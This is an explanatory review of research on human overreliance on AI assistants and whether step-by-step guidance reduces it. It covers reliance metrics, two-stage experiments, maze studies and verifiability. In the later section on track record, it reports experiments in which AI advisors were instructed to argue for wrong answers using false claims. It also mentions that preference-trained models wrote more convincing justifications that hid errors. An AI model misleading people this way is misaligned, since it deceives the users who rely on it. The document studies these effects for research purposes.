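# Does step-by-step guidance from AI assistants reduce overreliance compared with direct answers?

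## What is overreliance on an AI assistant, and how is it measured?

Overreliance on an AI assistant means following its output when the output is wrong, or when following it leaves the user no better off. Programmers overrely when they accept suggested code with a security hole in it, as do lawyers when they file a court brief citing cases that a language model made up. Underreliance is the opposite error of rejecting an output that would have improved the result. Appropriate reliance means following the assistant when it is right and one's own judgment when it is wrong.

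Assistants usually give a *direct answer*, which states the conclusion, with or without reasons. Reasons that accompany a stated answer are an *explanation*. One proposed remedy for overreliance is *guidance*: steps, hints or questions that leave at least the final conclusion to the user. A *withheld answer* is similar, giving the reasoning or evidence but no conclusion. Having to finish the work themselves may help people notice errors. But almost any design that makes an assistant less convenient to follow should lower overreliance, because people follow it less, and they may then ignore good advice as well as bad. Distinguishing better judgment from reluctance to follow the assistant requires careful definitions and a particular kind of experiment.

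*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) traces the vocabulary of overreliance to research on automation, where Parasuraman and Riley in 1997 distinguished misuse of a machine (relying on it too much) from disuse (relying on it too little). The same research introduced the term automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system instead of checking for oneself. People rarely defer this way on purpose, which is part of why it is hard to correct. The experimental method comes instead from psychology research on how people use advice from each other, in which a "judge" receives a recommendation from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. Around 2020, the number of studies with AI as the advisor surged.

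### Trust and reliance

Reliance is an act, unlike trust, which is an attitude. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, illustrate the difference with a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best option, or may trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation.

Trust calibration is how closely a user's confidence in an assistant matches how often the assistant is right. Someone who believes that an assistant with 70% accuracy is right 90% of the time over-trusts it. Good calibration helps, but a user who knows that the assistant is wrong 30% of the time still has to judge whether a given answer is correct.

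Asking people how much they trust an assistant is easy and common, but their answers predict behaviour only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's recommendation, so it accounted for about 18% of the variation. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from AI, but the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. So if users of a hint-giving assistant say that it made them more careful, that is not evidence that they caught its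 mistakes.

### The two-stage experiment

To observe overreliance directly, experimenters have participants answer a question alone, then answer it again after seeing the assistant's advice. Some of the advice is deliberately wrong.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used this procedure with 400 online workers to compare ways of presenting advice. Most of these lowered overreliance without improving appropriate reliance. Each participant answered two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with five options each, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographed jars. OpenAI's GPT-4o had generated the advice in advance. The experimenters randomly assigned good and bad advice at equal rates, and paid a small bonus for correct answers at both stages to motivate participants.

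An assistant that almost never errs gives participants almost no mistakes to catch, so researchers may deliberately include more. Schemmer and colleagues used a classifier that detected fake hotel reviews with 86% accuracy, but they chose the test reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. That error rate is far higher than most people would tolerate from a real assistant. The shares of good and bad advice that people follow can still be informative, but participants' overall scores don't apply to an assistant with a different error rate, and they may grow warier when they see so many mistakes.

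Experimenters can measure reliance only when a participant's first answer differs from the assistant's advice. If a participant picks option B, the assistant recommends B, and the participant stays with B, it is impossible to know whether they relied on the assistant or on themselves. Schemmer and colleagues and Bo and colleagues therefore leave out every case in which the first answer and the advice agree. For the jar estimates, where exact agreement almost never happens, Bo and colleagues treated a first guess within about 10% of the advice as agreement. They kept 87.1% of the LSAT answers and 88.8% of the estimates.

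The rest of the field has not settled on this rule. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, ten take what the review calls the traditional view, which counts a wrong final answer after wrong advice as overreliance even if the participant had given the same wrong answer beforehand. Another ten consider only cases where the participant initially disagreed with the advice. The remaining two use a scheme that measures how far the technology dominates the user, for better or worse. "Overreliance rates" from two experiments can therefore measure different things. Thirteen of the 22 experiments report a rate of overreliance, and only eight report a rate of underreliance.

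### The measures

Once the agreements are gone, every remaining case is a choice between one's own answer and the assistant's. Call the advice good if following it would improve the answer, and bad if it would not. Three numbers then describe how people handle it:

- Relative reliance on the assistant (RLR) = good advice followed / all good advice
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = bad advice rejected / all bad advice
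- Appropriate reliance ratio = RLR / (1 − RSR)

The rate of overreliance is 1 − RSR, the share of bad advice that people follow, and the rate of underreliance is 1 − RLR. The ratio compares how often people follow good advice with how often they follow bad advice. At 1.0, they follow both equally often, so their choices don't indicate which advice is good. Above 1.0, they can tell the difference to some extent.

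Schemmer and colleagues introduced the pair of rates in 2023, under slightly different names, and Bo and colleagues used the ratio with language models. Their definitions differ when the participant and the assistant give different wrong answers, which can happen on a question with five options. If the participant then switches to another wrong answer, Bo and colleagues count it as overreliance, because the switch gained nothing and the participant might have learned more by continuing to work on the problem. Schemmer and colleagues exclude this case because they require the first answer to have been right. On questions with two options, the definitions are equivalent because whenever the participant and the assistant disagree, exactly one of them is right.

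The rate at which people reject bad advice can mislead when it is read without the rate at which they follow good advice. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, participants who saw advice without explanations rejected 72% of the bad advice, which the researchers took as a sign that people were good at recognising wrong advice. But the same participants followed only 30% of the good advice, close to the 28% of bad advice they followed, so a simpler reading is that they were reluctant to change their minds about anything.

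Reluctance of this kind seems to be common when people have already committed to an answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on tasks ranging from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. They were therefore 1.7 times as likely to adopt correct advice as wrong advice, which is better than chance. Underreliance was still the more frequent failure, because people did not adopt about two thirds of the correct advice.

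Numerical answers need one more tool, because people can move part of the way. Weight of advice measures how far they go:

- Weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

If someone first guesses 400 beans, sees advice of 600 and settles on 450, the weight is 50/200, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. The formula can give extreme values when the first guess is close to the advice. One participant in Bo and colleagues' experiment went from 600 to 4,480 after seeing advice of 544, for a weight of −69.3. The researchers set such values aside.

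The measured rate of reliance also depends on how far a person must move toward the AI's advice for it to count. For the same behaviour in the jar task, 79.7% of trials counted as reliance with a threshold just above zero, 60.7% with a threshold of one half, and 32.7% when the test was nearly complete adoption. What counts as "good" advice also varies, since an estimate that is well off the truth can still help someone whose own guess was further off, and following it then counts as appropriate.

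### A worked example

In an invented example, users and an assistant disagree 100 times on questions with two options, and the assistant is right in 50 of those cases. One group of users gets direct answers. Two other groups answer the same questions with guidance, one with design A and the other with design B.

| | Good advice followed (of 50) | Bad advice followed (of 50) | RLR | RSR | Ratio | Right in the end (of 100) |
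|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 35 | 25 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 60 |
| Design A | 30 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 2.0 | 65 |
| Design B | 28 | 20 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 1.4 | 58 |

With direct answers, users end up right in 60 cases, 35 where they follow good advice and 25 where they reject bad advice. With Design A, they miss five useful corrections but avoid ten errors, so they get five more answers right. With Design B, they miss seven useful corrections and avoid five errors, so they get two fewer answers right than with direct answers.

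Both designs reduce overreliance, so a paper that reported only how much bad advice users followed could present either as a success. But only A improves users' judgment, because under B users followed 20% less of the good advice as well as 20% less of the bad. They could have got the same result without reading the advice, by ignoring every fifth piece they would otherwise have taken.

Interventions that reduce overreliance can also increase underreliance. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments on adding a second opinion to an AI's recommendation. When the second opinion was always shown, overreliance fell and underreliance rose, whether the opinion came from a peer or another AI model. When people could choose whether to ask a peer, overreliance fell in some cases without an increase in underreliance.

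However, the ratio ignores how much advice people use. A very suspicious user who follows two pieces of good advice and one piece of bad advice scores 2.0, the same as Design A, but ends up right only 51 times in 100. Researchers should therefore always report the two rates alongside the ratio.

Another way to separate discernment from general willingness comes from signal detection theory, a method first developed for judging how well observers pick out a signal from noise. Berger and colleagues apply it to advice. They treat good advice followed as a hit and bad advice followed as a false alarm, and compute two quantities:

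- Discrimination: d′ = z(RLR) − z(1 − RSR)
- Response bias: c = −½ [z(RLR) + z(1 − RSR)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve (0.50 becomes 0, and 0.70 becomes about 0.52). A higher d′ means people tell good advice from bad more reliably. A negative c means they lean towards accepting advice, and a positive c means they lean towards rejecting it. In the invented example, d′ is 0.52 for direct answers, 0.78 for Design A and 0.40 for Design B. By this measure, Design B makes people slightly worse at telling good advice from bad, even though the ratio doesn't change, because skipping advice regardless of its quality adds noise. Both designs also raise c from −0.26 to just above zero, so users in both groups are more sceptical of advice.

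A single score for "appropriate reliance" combines good advice followed and bad advice rejected, so it doesn't separate how often people follow the assistant from how well they tell good advice from bad. If the assistant is right more often than it is wrong, the score can rise just because people follow it more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but there was no evidence that participants had become better at telling correct advice from incorrect. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the two in its definition of reliance. It measures how far people fall short of the payoff a perfectly rational decision-maker would expect from the same task, and splits that shortfall into the part due to following the AI at the wrong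 overall rate and the part due to failing to tell apart the cases where they should and shouldn't follow it.

It is also unclear what "appropriate" reliance should mean when the user cannot check the assistant's answers. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time on a kind of question that its user has no means of judging. Following it every time is sensible, but one time in twenty the user will accept a wrong answer, and whether that counts as overreliance depends on the definition. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that researchers use one term for two ideas, and proposes distinguishing outcome-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the answer was correct, from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether following the assistant was a sensible policy. All the measures above grade by outcome, so they are fairest to users who can check an output against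 something other than the assistant's own assurance.

### What happens when people do not answer first

In a one-stage experiment, participants see the question and the advice together and answer once. Bo and colleagues suspect that this design inflates overreliance. Online workers have no stake in the task and little reason to start thinking if an answer is already on the screen, whereas someone who turns to a chatbot after struggling with a problem has already thought about it.

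Counting everyone who gives the assistant's wrong answer can also inflate measured overreliance. If 30 people in 100 would have chosen the wrong option anyway, and the assistant recommends that option, a one-stage experiment records at least those 30 as followers of bad advice, even if the advice changed nobody's mind. A comparison group without advice can correct for this on average, but it cannot show which individuals the advice swayed.

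*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two procedures directly. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings, with help from a diagnostic AI. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, and others only after making a provisional diagnosis. Those who diagnosed first agreed with the AI less, whether or not it was right, and they rarely revised their diagnosis when the AI contradicted it. The sample was small, but the participants were professionals doing their own job, whereas 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used lay participants. Among earlier comparisons with lay people, one found no difference between the procedures, and another found less reliance on wrong advice when people answered first.

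Requiring participants to answer first is itself an intervention. Researchers call an interface feature that makes the user think before accepting an output *cognitive forcing*, and a compulsory first answer is a clear example. Bo and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of their method. Many people paste a question straight into a chatbot without attempting it, and for them the two-stage figures probably understate overreliance. The procedure may also shrink the measured benefit of guidance, because the group given direct answers has also been made to think first. Two-stage figures are still acceptable for comparing designs, since both groups answer first, but they are a weak estimate of how often people accept wrong answers in daily life.

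These measures are harder to apply to conversations because they assume one recommendation, one decision and a known right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people use language models over many turns, accept parts of a reply and reject others, and may adopt the assistant's framing of a problem without following any recommendation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer to grade against. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest additional measures, such as how much of the assistant's text remains in the user's final draft and whether the user opens the cited sources.

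Reliance is harder to measure when the assistant gives guidance without stating a conclusion, because there is no stated answer to compare with the participant's choice. Bo and colleagues count a participant as following a withheld answer when the final choice matches the conclusion that the assistant's reasoning supports. This rule is reasonable, but it does not distinguish participants who tried to follow the reasoning and got lost from those who weighed it and rejected it. In the jar task, where the assistant left the last calculation to the participants, some gave final answers that went past the number it implied or moved away from it. A rise in relative self-reliance under guidance could therefore come partly from confusion.

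### Reliance, understanding and unaided performance

Even a perfect measure of reliance would cover only the moment of decision. People also use assistants to understand things, and they may later have to do the work alone, so understanding and unaided performance need separate tests. To test understanding, researchers could ask people to explain why an answer is correct or to find a planted error in an unfamiliar argument. To test unaided performance, they need to have people do the task after the assistant is taken away, preferably some time later.

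None of these results can substitute for another. A user who distrusts everything the assistant produces will reject bad advice without understanding any more than before. A student may follow correct answers all term, which is appropriate reliance each time, and then fail the exam. Ibrahim and colleagues use *overdependence* for this slower pattern, in which people let the system replace their own judgment and learning. They stress that it can arise with or without overreliance on particular outputs. Both overreliance and overdependence can lead to deskilling, the loss of abilities through disuse. Raees and Papangelis found that experiments on reliance rarely measure deskilling.

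An experiment that measures only overreliance can miss an improvement in people's decision-making skills. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with an alternative, such as the choice the person was likely to make. These explanations could improve people's own decision-making skills, but participants who saw them accepted wrong suggestions about as often as participants who saw ordinary, one-sided explanations.

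## What forms can step-by-step help take, and why might it make people check more?

Six common forms of help from an assistant, ordered roughly from least to most work left to the user, are a bare answer, an answer with an explanation, steps or evidence without the conclusion, a hint, a question, and shared work in a piece of software. The order can vary because a pointed question can reveal more of the answer than a vague hint, and in shared software the user and the assistant can divide the work in any way.

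Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, distinguishes tools that "recommend and defend" from "pre-conclusive" tools, which help people reason but leave the conclusion to them. This is the distinction between direct answers and guidance. Pre-conclusive help does not have to come in steps. For example, Koon discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Tim Miller in which the system supplies evidence for and against each option the user is considering.

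### One problem in six forms

Suppose a price of $100 rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. It rises to $120, then falls by 20% of $120, which is $24, so it ends at $96, a net change of −4%. The table shows the help that a correct assistant might give in each form, and the help from a mistaken one that treats the two changes as cancelling out.

| Form | Sound assistant | Mistaken assistant |
|---|---|---|
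| Answer alone | The price falls by 4%. | The price doesn't change. |
| Answer with explanation | It falls by 4%, because the second 20% comes off a higher price. | It doesn't change, because the percentages cancel. |
| Steps without the conclusion | The rise multiplies the price by 1.2. The fall multiplies the result by 0.8. Combine the two. | The rise is +20%. The fall is −20%. Add the two percentages. |
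| Hint | Think about what the second 20% is a percentage of. | Add the two percentages. |
| Question | If the price starts at $100, what is it after the rise, and what is 20% of that? | What do you get if you add +20% and −20%? |
| Shared spreadsheet | The assistant sets up a column of prices, and the user fills in the price after each change. | The assistant sets up a column of percentage changes, and the user adds them up. |

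If the mistaken assistant gives only its answer, the user can find the mistake only by solving the problem some other way. The explanation at least shows the faulty rule. A user who asks what each percentage is a percentage of will see that they don't cancel, but the answer is already there and nothing prompts the user to ask.

A user who follows the mistaken steps or the mistaken hint adds correctly, gets zero and may well stop there. The error is in the instruction, so the user is still relying on the AI, but for the method instead of the answer. The user may even feel surer of the wrong answer than someone who only read it, because they worked it out themselves.

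Leaving out the conclusion protects against the assistant's mistakes in the part of the work that the user takes over. Suppose the assistant had the right method but got the last multiplication wrong, giving 0.94, a fall of 6%. A direct answer would include that error, whereas a user who received only the steps would do the multiplication and get 0.96. But users make mistakes too. Someone who would have accepted a correct "4%" may multiply wrongly, or read 0.96 as a fall of 96%.

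Questions and shared software can expose even a mistaken method, depending on what the user has to produce. If a $100 price rises 20% and then falls 20%, a question about the price in dollars after each change leads the user to $96, whatever answer the assistant would have given. A column of prices shows 100, 120 and 96, so the user can see that the price ended lower than it started, but a column of percentages shows only 20, −20 and a total of 0, which looks correct.

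### Reasons to expect more checking, or less

Following a worked solution is often easier than producing one, so step-by-step guidance may help by making the AI's advice easier to check. If so, it should help most on hard problems whose steps are easy to follow, and showing the final answer below the steps should make little difference. People should also reject more bad advice without rejecting more good advice, since easier checking also helps them confirm right answers.

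Having to reach the conclusion themselves might instead force people to engage with steps they would otherwise skim. If so, the benefit should depend on leaving the answer out, and users should take longer. Even engaged users won't catch an error they lack the knowledge to recognise.

People who have reached their own conclusion can also compare it with the assistant's, if the assistant states one. The comparison is informative only if the two conclusions are independent. If a user follows the instruction to add the percentages and then sees the assistant's answer of "no change", the two answers will agree because they share a faulty method. When the answers differ, the user still has to work out which is right, so comparison should help most when users are fairly good at the task.

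However, fluent steps can also persuade people. If persuasion dominates, people who see steps should follow more advice, both good and bad. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) found signs that training can make this worse. They had language models judge whether answers to school maths problems were right, with and without the written justification. With justifications from an early version of one open model, the judges caught 71.7% of the wrong answers that they had accepted without a justification. With justifications from a version trained further towards responses that people prefer, they caught 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training polished the writing and so removed cues to the errors. The later version's remaining errors may also have been harder to spot.

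Extra effort may also make people skip the steps and guess, or go back to what they first thought. They would then follow less advice of both kinds, like the users of Design B in the earlier invented example.

### When is checking worth the effort?

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance is partly a strategic choice. Drawing on behavioural economics, they propose that people weigh, not always consciously, the effort of engaging with a task against what they expect to gain from it. This would explain why people who accept many automatic suggestions rarely send a suggested reply to an important email from their boss.

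They state the account in words, but a simple inequality captures the idea. A person checks when:

- p × q × V > C

Here p is how likely the person thinks the assistant is to be wrong, q is the chance that checking would find and fix the mistake, V is how much more a right answer is worth than a wrong one, and C is the effort of checking. Suppose an assistant is wrong one time in five and checking always works. If a right answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth 10 cents on average. If it earns one cent, checking is worth a fifth of a cent, and few people would put much effort into checking for that.

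This account could explain why many earlier experiments found that explanations did not reduce overreliance. An explanation lowers C only if checking it is easier than doing the task. In one earlier experiment, people could read either a passage or the AI's argument about it, and both took similar effort. In another, they could estimate the calories in a photographed meal or check the AI's estimate for each ingredient. The price problem has the same drawback, since reading two steps takes almost as much effort as trying the sum with $100.

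Withholding the answer makes it harder to accept without checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret cognitive forcing this way. But if checking doesn't also become easier, some people will just do the task alone.

The inequality also implies that people will check a better assistant less. If the error rate falls from one in five to one in fifty, the gain from checking drops from 10 cents to one cent, even though each mistake still costs the same.

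### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five online experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The mazes were 10 by 10 squares (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard). A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. When it was wrong, its explanation showed a path that cut through a wall, so anyone who traced the path could find the error. After practising with feedback, participants answered each test maze once, with the suggestion in view. The researchers measured how often they accepted wrong suggestions.

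| Study | Participants | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Suggested exit alone, or with the path highlighted on the maze | Highlights reduced overreliance in hard mazes, with no clear difference in easy or medium ones |
| 2 | 340 (170 new) | Highlighted path or written directions | Less overreliance with highlights in medium and hard mazes |
| 3 | 286 (31 new) | Five displays that made errors more or less obvious, in hard mazes | Less overreliance when errors were more obvious |
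| 4 | 114 | A bonus of $0.01 or $0.50 per correct hard maze | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | How much pay people would give up to get an explanation | More for harder mazes and for clearer explanations |

The differences are estimates from a statistical model, not percentages, and each has a 95% credible interval (a range that, according to the model, has a 95% chance of containing the true value). In Study 1, the estimated reduction from highlighting the path was 1.74 in hard mazes (interval 0.89 to 2.76), 0.92 in medium ones (−0.31 to 2.08) and 0.16 in easy ones (−1.68 to 2.17). Only the interval for hard mazes excludes zero. The interval for easy mazes is wide enough to be compatible with a sizeable effect in either direction, although the researchers take the result as support for their prediction of no difference. The intervals for medium and hard mazes also overlap.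 There is therefore good evidence that highlights help in hard mazes, but weaker evidence that they help more as mazes get harder. Participants' accuracy in hard mazes also rose, which suggests that they weren't just rejecting more suggestions indiscriminately.

The written directions are the closest thing in these experiments to step-by-step text. They listed every move on the AI's path ("left, up, right" and so on), which gave participants everything they needed to catch a wrong suggestion. Yet they had no detectable effect on overreliance compared with showing the exit alone, and overreliance was an estimated 1.63 higher than with highlights in both medium and hard mazes. Participants had to match a long list of words to the picture, which was about as much work as solving the maze. Complete and accurate steps are therefore not enough to reduce overreliance if they are tedious to check.

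The most effective display highlighted the path and changed its colour where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion, though each faced only three. This shows that people will reject an answer when they can see at a glance that it is wrong. The display is less useful as a model for real assistants, because software that can mark where the path hits a wall has already detected the error and could correct it.

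Raising the bonus from one cent to 50 cents reduced overreliance by an estimated 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46), as the account predicts. In the last study, participants chose between a suggested exit alone for 100 credits and an exit with an explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower payment over five choices to find the point where the two options seemed equally good. People gave up about 17 credits more for an explanation in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for highlights than for written directions. These differences were worth two cents or less, since 100 credits were worth at most ten cents.

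It is unclear how far the results extend beyond mazes. The team had earlier preregistered two experiments with questions about Wikipedia passages, in which the explanation highlighted the answer in the text. The effects looked small, and the researchers stopped early. They suspect that the hard version, with five paragraphs instead of one, was still easy to skim. Even if they are right, the support for the account comes from a visual puzzle with flawless explanations. All participants also saw the suggested exit, so the maze experiments did not test what happens when an assistant withholds its answer.

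There are also few explanations that are much easier to check than the task is to do. Helena Vasconcelos acknowledged this in *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, a 2023 news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), and added, "Maybe we need to build some."

### Explanations that make an answer checkable

People may be willing to check an answer but have no way to do so. Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. An explanation can allow this even if it has nothing to do with how the AI reached its answer, and a faithful description of the AI's process doesn't guarantee it.

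Their model case is also a maze. Finding a way through may take a long search, but you can check a drawn path just by tracing it. Many problems in computer science are like this. For example, it can be very hard to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match, but anyone can check a proposed colouring by looking at each connection.

Most explanations in the experiments that Fok and Weld reviewed do not work like this. Many highlight the words or factors that influenced the AI most. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm is enough to confirm where Einstein was born. But highlighted praise from the opening lines of a film review doesn't confirm that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to pan the film. Such an explanation is plausible even when the answer is wrong. An AI may also give a right answer for a bad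 reason. People may then reject the answer, and those who don't still have to solve the problem from scratch.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and by whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five cases with verifiable explanations, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence score. Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results had come out, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

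Verifiability is a matter of degree. Fok and Weld expect that highlighting 90% of the path through a maze would still help, because it leaves little to search. Some answers are also easier to verify than their opposites, since a path can prove that a maze has a way out, but a path that runs into a wall does not prove that it has none. What people need to see also depends on the question. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits, a path to one exit shows that people can reach it, but they would need the shortest paths to all three to check the answer.

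In the inequality above, verifiability affects q as well as C. If the steps give people no way to find an error, a larger bonus cannot help them find it. For example, no list of reasons from an assistant can establish whether a defendant will reoffend, even if the assistant leaves the conclusion to the user.

People can mistake text that is quick to read for text that is quick to check. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check facts that an AI had extracted from science news articles. About 30% of the extracted facts were wrong. People who saw the three most relevant paragraphs worked faster than those who had the whole article, and judged about as accurately. People who saw an AI-written explanation were also fast, but they missed more errors. Readers could compare the answer with the paragraphs, whereas the explanation mostly gave them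 reasons to accept it.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove a related point mathematically in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. If software computes an explanation entirely from the details of a case and the AI's prediction, the explanation adds no information for a perfectly rational person who already has both. The line "1.2 × 0.8" adds no facts to the price problem, so it can help only because real people don't extract everything that a problem contains. This view leaves more room for explanations than Fok and Weld's argument does, because an explanation might help by drawing attention to an overlooked detail, without proving the answer. Evidence from outside the problem, such as a passage from a source, can add information even for a perfect reasoner.

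What people can verify also depends on what they know. Fok and Weld draw on research into group problem-solving, in which psychologists found that a group working on a maths puzzle needed only one member with the right answer, provided that member could demonstrate it to the others. The others did not have to be able to solve the puzzle, but they had to know enough to recognise a correct solution. The same applies to someone using an assistant's steps. A user who believes that both percentages refer to the original price will see nothing wrong with adding them, and may reject the correct steps because they lead to a fall of 4%.

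## How do people judge whether an assistant's output is correct?

People often consult an assistant about things they don't know well, so they may have nothing to check its answer against. They can still judge the answer by its length, how confident it sounds, whether it mentions sources, how well the assistant has done before, and how much they think they know about the topic. These cues help only if they differ between right and wrong answers.

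### Length and confident wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people answers from three language models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The questions were either trivia or multiple-choice items ranging from school to professional level. The researchers picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

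A language model gives each possible answer a probability, which can serve as a measure of its confidence, but participants saw only the answer and a short explanation. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the model's probability was higher for the correct one about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' ratings were higher for the correct one only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the probabilities contained useful information about the models' errors, but little of it reached participants.

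In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. An answer could begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and it could come with a long explanation, a short one or none. The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones, depending on the model. Participants rated confident answers higher than hesitant ones, and longer answers higher than shorter ones. Yet they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with a long explanation (54% on the same measure) than with none (57%). The long explanations also gave more reasons, so it is unclear whether the reasons or the length raised the ratings.

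Confident wording becomes a useful cue when it matches the model's own confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings from cases where wording and confidence happened to match, and participants' ratings then separated right answers from wrong ones better. But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, mostly because they lacked the knowledge to pick the right answer even when they doubted the model's. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

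### Track record and feedback

People who can't judge an answer might still judge the assistant by its past accuracy. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants answered 30 counterintuitive two-option questions, such as whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. They rated their confidence in each answer and then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, usually an AI. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims.

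In the first four conversations, a "helpful" advisor always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth, the advisor always argued against the participant's answer. Participants who received feedback learned the correct answer after each conversation. The last three columns of the table show how many participants switched to the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation for each type of advisor.

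| Experiment | Participants | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI conversation | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation | 106 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation | 97 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: AI states an answer only | 103 | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: AI states an answer only | 114 | No | 19% | – | 16% |
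| 4: AI conversation | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: Human conversation | 123 | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The figures can't be compared across experiments because the final questions differed. In the first two experiments, participants were very unsure about the final question, and the AI was right about half the time. In the third, the final question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so everyone who switched gave up a right answer. In the fourth, participants were again confident, but they were wrong about half the time.

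"Helpful" therefore describes only the AI's past advice. In Experiment 3, 67% of the participants who had received feedback on a helpful AI gave up a correct answer they were sure of on its advice. The AI's good record made them more likely to accept its one error. After four errors in a row, 21% still gave up their correct answer.

Without feedback, the AI's record made no detectable difference to how often it persuaded people. In Experiment 3, the persuasion rate was 48% for the unhelpful AI and 38% for the helpful one, but the difference was not statistically significant. The same pattern appeared in Experiment 2 with questions people were unsure about. People relied heavily on the AI from the start, and their reliance fell mainly when feedback exposed its mistakes. In Experiment 4, participants who disagreed with the AI in the first conversation adopted its answer 83% of the time, compared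 with 50% for those who disagreed with a human advisor.

Participants sometimes noticed that an AI advisor was poor and followed it anyway. In Experiment 1, they rated the unhelpful AI's reliability at an average of 2.5 out of 7, but 61% adopted its final answer. Some would have switched anyway because they were unsure, and the researchers estimated the chance rate at about 40%. In Experiment 2, people judged that the unhelpful AI had made more errors than the helpful one but were just as likely to follow it.

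Outside experiments, people rarely find out quickly whether an assistant's answer was correct. Someone who takes an assistant's advice on a job application may hear nothing for weeks, and a rejection could have many causes. People may therefore use an assistant for a long time without learning how often it is wrong.

### The effect of conversation

In Experiment 3, Jones and colleagues compared conversations to a single message that stated which answer was correct. They call this message a "hint", but it was a direct answer without reasons. Conversations persuaded 42% of participants overall, and the single message persuaded 17%.

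Guidance is often a dialogue, so a hint or question from a tutoring assistant may influence people more than the same words on a static page. But the AI in these experiments was arguing for a position, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of dialogue from the effect of hearing reasons. An assistant that asks questions without arguing for a conclusion may be less persuasive.

Conversation also seems to have made errors easier to notice. In the first four rounds of Experiment 3, participants without feedback who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer more often in conversations (81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong) than with bare answers (25% and 32%). Conversation therefore increased reliance on wrong answers, but increased reliance on right answers more. This comparison was exploratory, and the difference was not detectable in the first conversation.

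The benefit depended on how sure people already were. Across all four experiments, a statistical model predicted that an AI arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points when the participant was 90% confident in the opposite answer, but only about one point at 50% confidence. People who were confident and right became much harder to persuade. Those who were unsure, and so had the most reason to ask for help, were about as easy to persuade of a wrong answer as of a right one.

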